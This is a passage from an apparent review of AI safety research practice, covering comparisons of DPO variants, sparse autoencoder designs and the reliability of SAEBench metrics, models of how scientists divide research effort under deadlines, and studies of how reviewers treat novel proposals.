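Li's results give little reason to assume that training methods with similar mathematics scores are similarly safe. Models trained with five different methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, the kind of problem they had trained on, but by only 0.5 points on a harder set of mathematics problems. Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the training task. However, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one on tests of general reasoning. Training on school mathematics had barely affected those abilities, so there was almost no room for the methods to produce different scores.

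Variants could also differ in two ways that matter more for safety than a few points on GSM8K. First, the reference model limits how far training can change a model, and SimPO and ORPO remove it. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse when they tuned SimPO properly, but they acknowledge that without this limit a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers got worse. Second, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises beyond its training data compared with methods that use a separate reward model.

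A direct test would train small models with the same 20 methods on preferences about harmful requests, using working seeds and proper tuning, and compare how the models respond to attacks. This would be cheap, since Li's 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours of training, or about $90 at the paper's estimate of $3 an hour. Larger models would cost more, but Li's reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters suggests that testing small ones wouldn't be enough.

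## Controlled tests of sparse autoencoder designs

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs are harder to compare than variants of DPO, which researchers can score by counting correct answers. Nobody knows which features a language model really uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's features against a correct list. They have instead compared designs with proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for the outcome that matters. An audit in May 2026 found that most of these metrics could not reliably distinguish similar designs.

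### How an SAE works

Let x be the list of numbers that makes up a model's internal activity at one point, for one token. The encoder computes the longer list of features, f, and the decoder rebuilds x from it:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training sets the matrices W and V and the constants b and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on with some positive strength. Each column of V is one feature's direction in the model's activity. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

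With so many features available, an SAE could rebuild x in countless ways that would mean nothing to a reader. Training therefore also has to keep most features off. The original design does this with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse, and most new designs have been attempts to improve this trade-off. The trade-off is only a proxy for what researchers want. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE of unlimited size could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and still explain nothing.

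### The sequence of designs

The L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly features are active. Suppose a feature's true strength is 1, the SAE's estimate is f, and the penalty coefficient λ is 1. The loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1/2, so the SAE outputs half the true strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) addressed this "shrinkage" by splitting the encoder into one part that selects which features are active and another that estimates their strengths, with the penalty applied only to the first. In typical settings, the Gated SAE needed half as many active features as the original design for a comparable reconstruction.

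Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their TopK design keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose the number of active features instead of searching for the right λ. They also changed training to prevent "dead" features, which stop activating. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died, but only 7% did in a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4. TopK's reconstructions were about as good as Gated's.

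*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each feature. Activations below the threshold become zero and those above it pass through unchanged, which removes weak false activations without shrinking real ones. JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as good as TopK's and often slightly better.

TopK has a different fault, as it uses the same number of features for every token, however much there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) tested a design that instead limits the average number of features per token across a batch. Some tokens then used a single feature and others more than 80. BatchTopK beat TopK, but its results against JumpReLU were mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK's reconstructions were always more accurate, but substituting them into the model harmed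 its predictions less than substituting JumpReLU's only at the sparsest setting.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to reduce absorption, a fault caused by sparsity in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". If a larger SAE also has a feature just for "Lily", it can use one fewer active feature by switching the general one off whenever "Lily" appears. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild x using only its first few features, then again using a larger group that includes them, and so on. The early features can't leave gaps for later ones to fill, so they tend to stay general, but the reconstruction is slightly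 worse.

All five changes are incremental variants, and some are similar despite their different names. A Gated SAE whose two parts share weights is mathematically equivalent to an SAE with JumpReLU-style thresholds. BatchTopK also switches to a JumpReLU function after training, with a single threshold for all features. These three designs differ mainly in how they find the threshold.

There was much less evidence that the newer features were easier to understand. A small double-blind study with expert raters did not establish whether Gated features were more interpretable than the original kind. Raters also found JumpReLU, TopK and Gated features about equally interpretable. The BatchTopK paper did not test interpretability directly.

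Even reconstruction scores can make an SAE look better than it is. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activity at one point in the network with their largest SAE's reconstruction of it. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common scale where deleting the activity scores 0% and leaving it unchanged scores 100%. But the altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

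### SAEBench and its metrics

Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench in March 2025 to measure more of what SAE users care about. They scored over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics, including these five:

- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from only a few features.
- Automated interpretability has a language model describe a feature, then checks whether the description predicts when the feature switches on.
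- RAVEL tests whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still knows that Parisians speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession, then tests whether deleting the gender features removes the bias.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features for one profession and checks that classifiers for other professions still work.

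Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics despite mediocre reconstruction scores, so anyone who looked only at reconstruction would have passed over them. But two of those five metrics, SCR and TPP, did badly in the audit, so the result supports broader testing less strongly than it first seemed to.

### The audit of SAEBench

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of the evaluations in SAEBench, which had become the standard suite. Chanin is also a co-author of SAEBench.

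The first test scored the same SAE five times and changed only the random seed of the evaluation. Any spread in the scores had to be noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The table shows the result for some of the metrics. The number in brackets is how many features the metric uses or deletes, and sae-probes is a later version of sparse probing.

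| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes (5) | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing (1) | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR (10) | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP (50) | 0.094 | 0.083 |

At its standard setting of ten features, TPP was even worse. The mean score was 0.025 and the smallest reliable difference was about 0.04, so one SAE could score more than double another and the difference might still be due to chance.

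Because a metric can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on synthetic data made from 16,384 known features, and checked whether the metrics gave higher scores to SAEs whose features matched the true ones. Sparse probing did reasonably well. With 16 features, its rank correlation with true quality was 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the kind of concept. At their standard settings, TPP's correlation was −0.03 and SCR's was 0.65. When SCR deleted 500 features, its correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even at SCR's standard setting, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

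However, the better metrics can miss a serious fault. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE so that its features pointed in the wrong directions. The broken SAE scored 0.857 on sparse probing, against 0.858 for the intact one, because sparse probing uses only the encoder. The scores for sae-probes and automated interpretability did not fall either. SCR, TPP and RAVEL scores all fell sharply, so the two worst metrics in the audit can detect a fault that the most reliable one misses.

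The third test was closest to what designers of new variants do. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAE designs that differed only in how many nested sizes they sampled at each training step, using three seeds for each design. For each of 34 scores, many of them the same metric at different settings, Chanin estimated how much of the variation came from the design, from the training seed and from fluctuations during training.

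The design accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores. Pure noise would produce a share that large less than once in a thousand tries, so those seven scores did reflect real differences between designs. But four of them were basic training statistics, such as the reconstruction error. The other three were two versions of sae-probes and one part of RAVEL.

On nine of the 34 scores, a different design won with each of the three seeds. This is weaker evidence than the seven-of-34 result. Three random picks from four designs are all different with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or 0.375, so picking winners at random would give three different winners on about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin treats the nine cases only as an illustration.

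The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 across four SAEs that Chanin had deliberately made very different, but only 0.08, or almost no agreement, across the four similar ones. SAEBench is therefore most reliable when the differences are large, and researchers need it least in those cases. In the runs with very different SAEs, SCR and TPP scores at the 500-feature setting also fell as training went on. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

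The training tests used a single language model and three seeds, the minimum for separating these sources of variation. A bigger difficulty is that the four similar designs might be equally good, in which case a metric that fails to separate them is working properly. Some of the steadier scores did separate the designs, but they ranked different ones first. Reconstruction error was best on every seed when training sampled one nested size, while the sae-probes score with five features was best when it sampled two.

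### Progress through small comparisons

Researchers try to improve SAE designs through a long series of small comparisons. One changes the penalty or the activation function and reports better scores, and others build on that design. Noisy scores can lead them to build on a worse design. Suppose a new design would score 0.005 higher than the old one on one-feature sparse probing if there were no noise. Given the noise that Chanin measured, a researcher who scores each SAE once will pick the worse design about 35% of the time. Scoring each SAE five times reduces this to about 19%.

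Rescoring doesn't remove random variation from training. For this metric, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variation in Chanin's 12 runs, and the design accounted for 5%. Researchers would have to train each design several times to average out the effect of the seed. That takes more computing but is feasible, since each of these runs took about three hours on one high-end GPU.

Later work can inherit the problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) justifies building on the Matryoshka design partly by its SAEBench results, including SCR. Other evidence still supports the design. It did well on absorption, which Chanin did not audit because that metric measures one fault rather than overall quality. Bussmann and colleagues also tested it on artificial data with known features. An ordinary SAE's general features failed to activate on some inputs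 where they applied, and the Matryoshka SAE did not have this fault. They had built the data to produce absorption, so the test shows that the design can fix the fault but not how much the fault matters in a real language model.

Finding no difference between SAE designs means much less than finding none between DPO variants. If two SAE designs get the same scores, one may still be a real improvement that the field cannot detect. Neither the lack of a clear winner nor a small lead therefore shows how much a variant adds. SAE researchers have no outcome comparable to deaths in a clinical trial of a heart drug.

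There may be no single quality for the metrics to measure. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) broke down the features of one SAE by training another on its decoder. A feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Smaller SAEs missed some information altogether. Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs don't find a unique and complete list of features, and recommended trying several sizes for each task. If they are right, one SAE can be better than another only for a particular purpose, and metrics that reflect different purposes should sometimes disagree. But this can't explain all the disagreement in the audit. One-feature and ten-feature sparse probing are nearly the same test, yet their rankings of the similar SAEs had a correlation of −0.4.

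Better measurement seems possible. The most reliable metric in the audit was sae-probes, an incremental variant of sparse probing that mainly increases the number of datasets from five to 113 and tunes the classifier more carefully.

### Simple baselines and DeepMind's change of priority

Comparing SAEs with each other can't show whether any of them is worth using. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their own tasks. Chanin cites two other comparisons from 2025 that reached similar conclusions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression, including when data were scarce or labels were wrong. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards a chosen behaviour, SAEs did worse than both prompting and a method that takes the difference between the model's average activity on two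 sets of examples.

These results are more troubling for SAEs than the audit is, because they depend less on guesses about what a good feature looks like. If a monitor has to detect harmful requests, its detection accuracy is close to what we want to measure.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team obtained similar results on a safety-related detection task, and announced in 2025 that it was giving SAE research lower priority. Seven of the eight people who wrote the announcement had also worked on Gated SAEs, so they were evaluating their own work. DeepMind continued some work on SAEs, and that same year released Gemma Scope 2, a collection that includes Matryoshka SAEs.

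Bussmann and colleagues were more hopeful. They argued that other SAE faults might be easier to fix than they look, because the simple training change in their Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption and similar faults, which people had thought might be fundamental barriers. This is a reasonable argument for more research on SAE designs, but it doesn't address the comparisons with baselines, because a Matryoshka SAE can outperform every other SAE and still do worse than logistic regression.

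A better defence is that SAEs and classifiers serve different purposes. Logistic regression needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find, while an SAE can find patterns that nobody thought to label. *BehaviorBox* (2025), for instance, uses an SAE to look for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. Leask and colleagues also think that SAEs may be useful tools even if their features are not the model's basic units. If an SAE does worse than a classifier on a known concept, that is weak evidence against using SAEs for discovery. But it is hard to score how well a method finds things that nobody knew to look for, so this defence makes the measurement problem more important.

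### SAE research in late 2026

SAEs remain a standard tool despite these results. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey from November 2026 by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still introduces feature extraction mainly through SAEs. It doesn't name a best design, and says the choice depends on the purpose, the part of the model, its size and the budget. The unsolved problems it lists include dead features, absorption and features that change with the training seed. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

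Researchers have kept proposing new variants and new tests, such as *CE-Bench* (2025). *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which came out two months after the audit, builds on BatchTopK and lets features have different timescales. In their survey, Barez and colleagues set out a framework for evaluating claims about model internals. They say it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

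## Models of why researchers choose small steps

Researchers kept proposing variants of DPO and SAEs after controlled tests had found little difference between the existing ones. Philosophers of science have built simple models that show how honest researchers, each making a reasonable choice, can still crowd onto one method. They have also used such models to work out which rewards would spread researchers across different methods.

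### Competition for credit

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. Each chemist can either study X-ray images or make guesses and test them with toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give the better chance, so everyone uses them. But only the toy models would have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

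Kitcher thought that real sciences benefit from stubborn minorities. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move the continents, yet a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift. Even if du Toit was being unreasonable, geology was better off with a few people like him.

A small example shows how the model works. Suppose 20 researchers can choose between a safe method and a bold one. If n people use the safe method and m use the bold one, the chances that each method works are

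safe: 0.8(1 − e^(−0.4n))

bold: 0.3(1 − e^(−0.4m))

The 0.8 and 0.3 are the chances of success with unlimited researchers, and the 0.4 sets how quickly the chance approaches that limit as researchers join. One person working on the safe method has a 26% chance of success, five have 69%, and ten have 79%, so later researchers add very little.

If all 20 researchers choose the safe method, which is more likely to work, the community has an 80.0% chance of solving the problem. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, moving one researcher to the bold method raises this to 81.9%, because the twentieth person on the safe method adds almost nothing and the first person on the bold method might succeed if the safe one fails. The best split is 13 researchers on the safe method and 7 on the bold one, which gives an 85.3% chance.

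Kitcher also derived a simpler formula, which would put the best split at 11 and 9. But it assumes that at most one method can work, and that assumption can't hold here because the ceilings add up to more than 1. When both can work, some of the bold method's successes are redundant, so fewer people should pursue it.

Suppose the researchers care only about credit, and everyone on a successful method has an equal chance of getting it. With 15 people on the safe method and five on the bold one, each has about a 5% chance of credit. Someone who left the safe method would become one of six on the bold one, and their chance would fall from 5.3% to 4.5%. Someone who moved the other way would also lose slightly, so the split is stable. It gives the community an 85.0% chance of success, nearly as good as the best split. In this example, credit-seeking researchers do better as a group than high-minded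 ones who all follow the best evidence.

This depends on a lone researcher being able to make some progress. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method needs a critical mass of people. Suppose a method's chance of success reaches its ceiling with five researchers, and with a smaller number n it is the ceiling multiplied by (3n² − 2n³/5)/25. If all 20 start on the safe method, each has a 4% chance of credit. Anyone who switched to the bold method alone would have about 3%, so nobody switches. Two people who switched together would each have 5.3%, and others would then have reason to follow until the split was again 15 and 5.

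Kitcher concluded that laboratory heads who can move several people at once make a community more flexible. A funder might do the same for an unpopular AI safety agenda by backing a small team instead of scattered individuals. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues more generally that institutions help divide the work, so the split doesn't depend only on individual ambition. This is especially true of AI companies, where managers can assign people to projects.

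Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain the priority rule, the custom of rewarding only whoever makes a discovery first. Making the same discovery a second time adds little, and Strevens argues that the rule helps to allocate people and money among research programmes in a way that benefits society. The rule still seems harsh on someone who comes second by a week after years of work.

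The priority rule discourages replication. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Strevens's defence of the rule relies on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. This is a concern for AI safety because much of the best evidence on DPO variants and SAE metrics came from people who retested existing methods. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, add that credit depends on how news of a discovery spreads, so the rule can put some researchers at a disadvantage.

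### Rewards for visible output

Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. That is reasonable in chemistry, where researchers can check a proposed structure, but nobody can yet check whether a method will keep an AI system far more capable than today's safe. Employers and funders therefore have to reward visible output such as papers, tools and benchmark scores, as they do in Wentworth's story about why Bob stays in the field.

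Suppose a funder starts with 100 safe projects and 100 bold ones, and each year renews only those that produced something. A safe project has an 80% chance of producing something each year, and a bold one has a 20% chance. The number of safe projects falls to 80, then 64, then 51, while the number of bold ones falls to 20, then 4, then about 1. After three years nearly all the surviving projects are safe, even though the funder had no preference for safe projects.

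The example's most important assumption is that a project's output is unrelated to whether it solves the problem. If bold projects that produce nothing for a year are usually hopeless, the funder is right to drop them. The example also assumes that each year's result is independent of the last, that no project changes its approach, and that no new projects start.

The last assumption makes the result more extreme. If 100 new projects of each kind started every year, the field would settle at about 500 safe projects and 125 bold ones. Bold projects would still make up a smaller share of the field than of the funder's intake, but they wouldn't disappear.

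How often the funder checks matters just as much. If it reviewed the original 200 projects only once, after three years, and kept every project that had produced anything, about 99 safe projects and 49 bold ones would survive. The researchers and their chances of success are the same, but a bold project now needs only one success in three years instead of three in a row.

Rewarding output also weakens the incentive that led Kitcher's ambitious chemists to spread out across methods. The twentieth chemist to use X-rays has to share the credit with 19 others, whereas the inventor of the twentieth DPO variant gets their own paper. If a safe project has an 80% chance of yielding a paper however many similar projects exist, a researcher who wants papers has no reason to avoid a crowded method. The community ends up with 20 people on the safe method and none on the bold one, as it did when everyone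 followed the best evidence. In practice, reviewers and readers probably tire of similar papers eventually, so some incentive to spread out remains.

### Followers and mavericks

The researchers in Kitcher's model know how promising each method is, but those simulated in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) have to find out by exploring. The simulation represents a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one approach, a particular combination of questions, instruments, analysis and background theory, and its height represents the significance of what researchers would learn from it. Most of the grid is flat, but it has two hills.

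Researchers start on the flat ground and know only their immediate surroundings. "Followers" look for an already explored neighbouring square that is more significant than their own. "Mavericks" prefer unexplored squares.

In 100 runs with ten followers, no group found both peaks, while groups of ten mavericks found both 99% of the time, after 80 steps on average. A group of 400 followers explored only 17% of the significant squares, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. Adding ten mavericks to a group of 100 followers made less difference, which Weisberg and Muldoon took as a sign that the mavericks were also helping the followers, not just exploring by themselves. Since maverick research probably costs more, they concluded that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks.

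The apparent benefit of adding mavericks came largely from a programming error that left followers stuck, so it is weak evidence that AI safety should keep its incremental researchers and add a few bold ones. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found that the code let followers move to an explored square that was only as significant as their own. On flat ground, a follower would take one step, return to the explored square it had just left, and repeat this forever.

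With the error corrected, 100 followers explored 23% of the significant squares alone and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks still added their own discoveries, but they no longer helped the followers. Mavericks were better at finding the peaks than researchers who moved like a flock of birds, keeping a small distance from their neighbours but heading in a similar direction, but only in groups of up to about 30. Alexander and colleagues also tried more complicated maps and concluded that whether diversity helps depends on features of the map that researchers may not be able to know.

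In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) makes two objections that would apply even if the code had been correct. First, by Weisberg and Muldoon's own measures, a community of only mavericks outperformed every mixture of mavericks and followers, so the simulation gave little reason to have any followers. Second, the followers spent much of their time repeating work that others had done, which brought no benefit in the simulation. Real researchers have little reason to repeat work when they can build on it, as the economist John Hicks built on Keynes's *General Theory*.

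In Thoma's alternative model, cautious researchers build on earlier work without duplicating it, which is closer to what people do when they invent a variant of DPO. A mixture of cautious and adventurous researchers does better than a uniform community under many conditions, but only if the researchers are fairly flexible about changing topics and know something about work unlike their own. AI safety researchers may not always have that knowledge, as Casper's complaint about renamed ideas suggests.

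These simulations are useful for testing whether an argument for variety is internally consistent, but they can't determine what share of AI safety researchers should be mavericks, because the best mixture depends on the invented map and the rules for moving around it.

### Caution in biomedical research

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, studied scientists' real choices using millions of papers and patents from 30 years of research on chemicals in biology and medicine. They treated molecules and other things that scientists study as points in a network, and published relationships between them as links. A project counted as more difficult if it linked points that were farther apart. They then inferred the strategy that best explained which links scientists had published.

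Chemists and biologists typically followed a conservative strategy of adding knowledge around molecules that were already important, and they became more cautious over time. This strategy was efficient when a network was new and suited careers that require steady output, but it was inefficient for exploring a mature network. Rzhetsky and colleagues simulated thousands of alternative strategies and found that discovery would be substantially faster if scientists took more risks and published their failures.

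This is the best evidence here that researchers choose smaller steps than is ideal for their field. However, counting links gives a minor relationship between two obscure molecules much the same weight as one that leads to a drug. The published record also leaves out many bold experiments that failed, so scientists may attempt bold work more often than they publish it.

A young field may therefore do well to build on its few working methods at first. AI safety is young, which partly justifies its incremental work, but this justification is weaker for a method that already has dozens of variants. The recommendation to publish failures applies to fields of any age. DeepMind's announcement that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than hoped on a safety task probably saved other teams some time.

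### How short timelines change the best mix

None of these models includes a deadline, but many AI safety researchers think they face one. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a research nonprofit, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI.

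Outsiders can't fully check that estimate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, saying it could help competitors. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts imply. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

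Kitcher's model can show how a deadline affects the best split. In its simpler version, dividing the community is worthwhile only if

kN > ln(p₁/p₂)

where N is the number of researchers, k is how quickly each one helps, and p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings of the better and worse methods. Less time means a smaller k, so a short enough deadline favours putting everyone on the better method. Kitcher reached a similar conclusion about choosing between rival theories, where dividing the work stops paying if immediate action is valuable enough.

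Suppose the 0.4 in the earlier example represents four years of work, so one year is worth 0.1. The table gives the best split of the 20 researchers for different deadlines, again assuming that the methods succeed or fail independently.

| Time left | Ceiling of safe method | Best split (safe, bold) | Chance of success | Chance if all 20 choose safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 0.8 | 13, 7 | 85.3% | 80.0% |
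| Two years | 0.8 | 16, 4 | 80.6% | 78.5% |
| One year | 0.8 | 20, 0 | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| One or four years, equally likely | 0.8 | 17, 3 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| One year | 0.4 | 12, 8 | 39.9% | 34.6% |

With the original ceilings, shortening the deadline from four years to one moves everybody to the safe method. One year isn't enough time to exhaust the safe method's possibilities, so each person contributes more by working on it than on the bold one. This supports responding to short timelines by improving methods that companies can use now.

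The answer is very different in the last row, which has the same one-year deadline but assumes an even chance that the safe method can't solve the problem, however many people work on it. This halves the safe method's ceiling to 0.4, so eight of the 20 researchers should work on the bold method. If the safe method certainly couldn't work, all 20 should choose the bold one, even though they would have only a 26% chance of success. The disagreement over whether today's methods will carry over to much stronger systems therefore matters at least as much as the deadline.

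The example may overstate the value of the bold method, because it assumes that both methods respond equally quickly to extra effort. A new theory of agency could easily take longer to develop than another improvement to preference training, and a project that needs five years can't help in a one-year emergency. If the bold method were half as fast in the last row, the best split would be 15 and 5, and it would be only about one percentage point better than putting everyone on the safe method.

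AI help could partly make up for the lost time. If it doubled the speed of both kinds of research, researchers could do two years of work in one, and the best split with the original ceilings would go back to 16 and 4. But AI might speed up the safe method more, because AI systems can run and score many experiments on an existing method more easily than they can judge an unfamiliar theory.

The forecasts are too unstable to justify planning around a single date. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median forecast for an AI that companies would value more than all their human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. Three months later the group shortened its forecasts sharply. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work whether the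 crucial events happen in 2027 or later. In the table, three people stay on the bold method if it is uncertain whether one or four years are left, compared with none if the deadline is certain to be in one year.

These splits are for a whole field, so someone choosing a project also needs to know what everyone else is doing. If the best split of 20 researchers is 16 on the safe method and 4 on the bold one, but 19 already use the safe method, the next person to change projects should choose the bold one, even though the safe method is more likely to work. By the same reasoning, a researcher can think that iterative alignment is the most promising approach and still do more good by working on another.

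The deadline also depends partly on what people do about it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If governments or companies gained several years that way, more of the slow, bold projects would have time to produce results.

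## Studies of how reviewers, funders and training programmes treat new ideas

Researchers choose projects partly by guessing what funders will pay for and what reviewers will accept. Scientists abandon between a third and a half of the proposals that funders turn down, according to *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016). The best studies of whether reviewers penalise new ideas come from medicine and physics, and their findings for proposals are the opposite of their findings for finished papers.

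### Randomly assigned grant reviewers

Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school asked for short proposals on hormone-related diseases and received 150. It recruited 142 of its own researchers as evaluators and gave each a random set of 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what other evaluators thought.

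Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by novelty, measured as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life science papers. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. Twelve keywords form 66 pairs, so a proposal with six new pairs would have a raw novelty of 6/66, or 9%.

Evaluators' scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and most of the penalty for novelty fell on the most novel fifth. A straight-line estimate misses this pattern, but it puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below an otherwise similar proposal with the least novelty, which is about one standard deviation of the scores.

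The experiment randomised which evaluators scored each proposal but not how novel the proposals were, so the penalty could partly reflect real weaknesses in the most novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the applicants' records and for features such as proposal length, but they acknowledge that very novel work might have worse prospects on average. The estimate also uses only the 689 scores for which they had full information about the applicant. With about 14 evaluators per proposal, those scores cover only about 50 proposals, which is not many for an analysis with so many adjustments.

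The evidence on expertise is stronger because it comes from the random assignment. Evaluators scored proposals about one point lower when the subject was closest to their own work than when it was farthest away, perhaps because experts notice more faults. If AI safety reviewers behave similarly, a specialist in sparse autoencoders would score a new variant of them lower than an outsider would, which ought to discourage work on variants.

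The choice of evaluators can change which projects win. When Boudreau and colleagues simulated a ranking that used only the closest experts, proposals moved by more than 30 places on average. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), which studied 354 evaluators and 101 entries in a NASA robotic arm competition, argues that a mixture of expertise helps organisations recognise innovation.

### Finished papers at 49 journals

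In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) found no such penalty at journals. They obtained confidential records for 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the life science journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. They used Uzzi's method to measure novelty, looking for unusual pairs of journals in each manuscript's references.

The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, after adjusting for features such as the number of authors. This preference came mostly from editors. Among manuscripts that reviewers had liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 points more often, and at *Cell* the difference was 18.1 points. Reviewers showed no strong preference, and they did not disagree more about novel work.

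Conventional papers did even better. The journals accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* went against this pattern. Uzzi's method allows a paper to be both novel and conventional, and papers that added a few unusual connections to a familiar body of work were generally the safest to submit. Many good incremental papers fit that description, as do some original ones.

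Missing data make the preference for novelty less certain. Teplitskiy and colleagues needed a published reference list to score a manuscript, so they left out rejected papers that they couldn't trace to another journal, including about half of those that *Cell* had rejected. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary manuscripts and accepts 30 of each. If novel papers are harder to publish elsewhere, researchers might trace only 23 of the rejected novel papers but 35 of the rejected ordinary ones. The journal would then appear to accept 57% of novel papers and 46% of ordinary ones, even though it accepted both at the same rate.

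Teplitskiy and colleagues checked some *Cell* manuscripts in their original form and got similar results. But that check included only papers that were eventually published somewhere, so it doesn't solve the problem.

Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) summarises a study of about 700,000 publications in which more novel papers took longer to get through review. Unfamiliar methods take longer to check, so the delay need not reflect prejudice, but it is still a problem for researchers who think they have only a few years.

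### Proposals without results

The two main studies measured novelty differently and covered different fields, but the stage of the research, proposal or finished paper, probably explains much of their disagreement. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers who like surprising ideas still reject them as proposals and accept them as papers, because only the papers contain results that can convince a sceptic that the idea works.

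Selection before submission probably matters too. Many bold projects fail, and researchers never write them up, so the novel work that journals receive is better on average than the novel work that funders receive.

If this explanation is right, journals that welcome new ideas won't help much when nobody will fund the work that leads to them. The problem should be smaller for AI safety experiments that a student can run in a week, since the student can attach results to the application. It should be worse for theory, or for experiments that need a large training run before they produce results. A funder could end up supporting mostly cheap empirical projects without preferring them in principle.

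### Longer funding with room for failure

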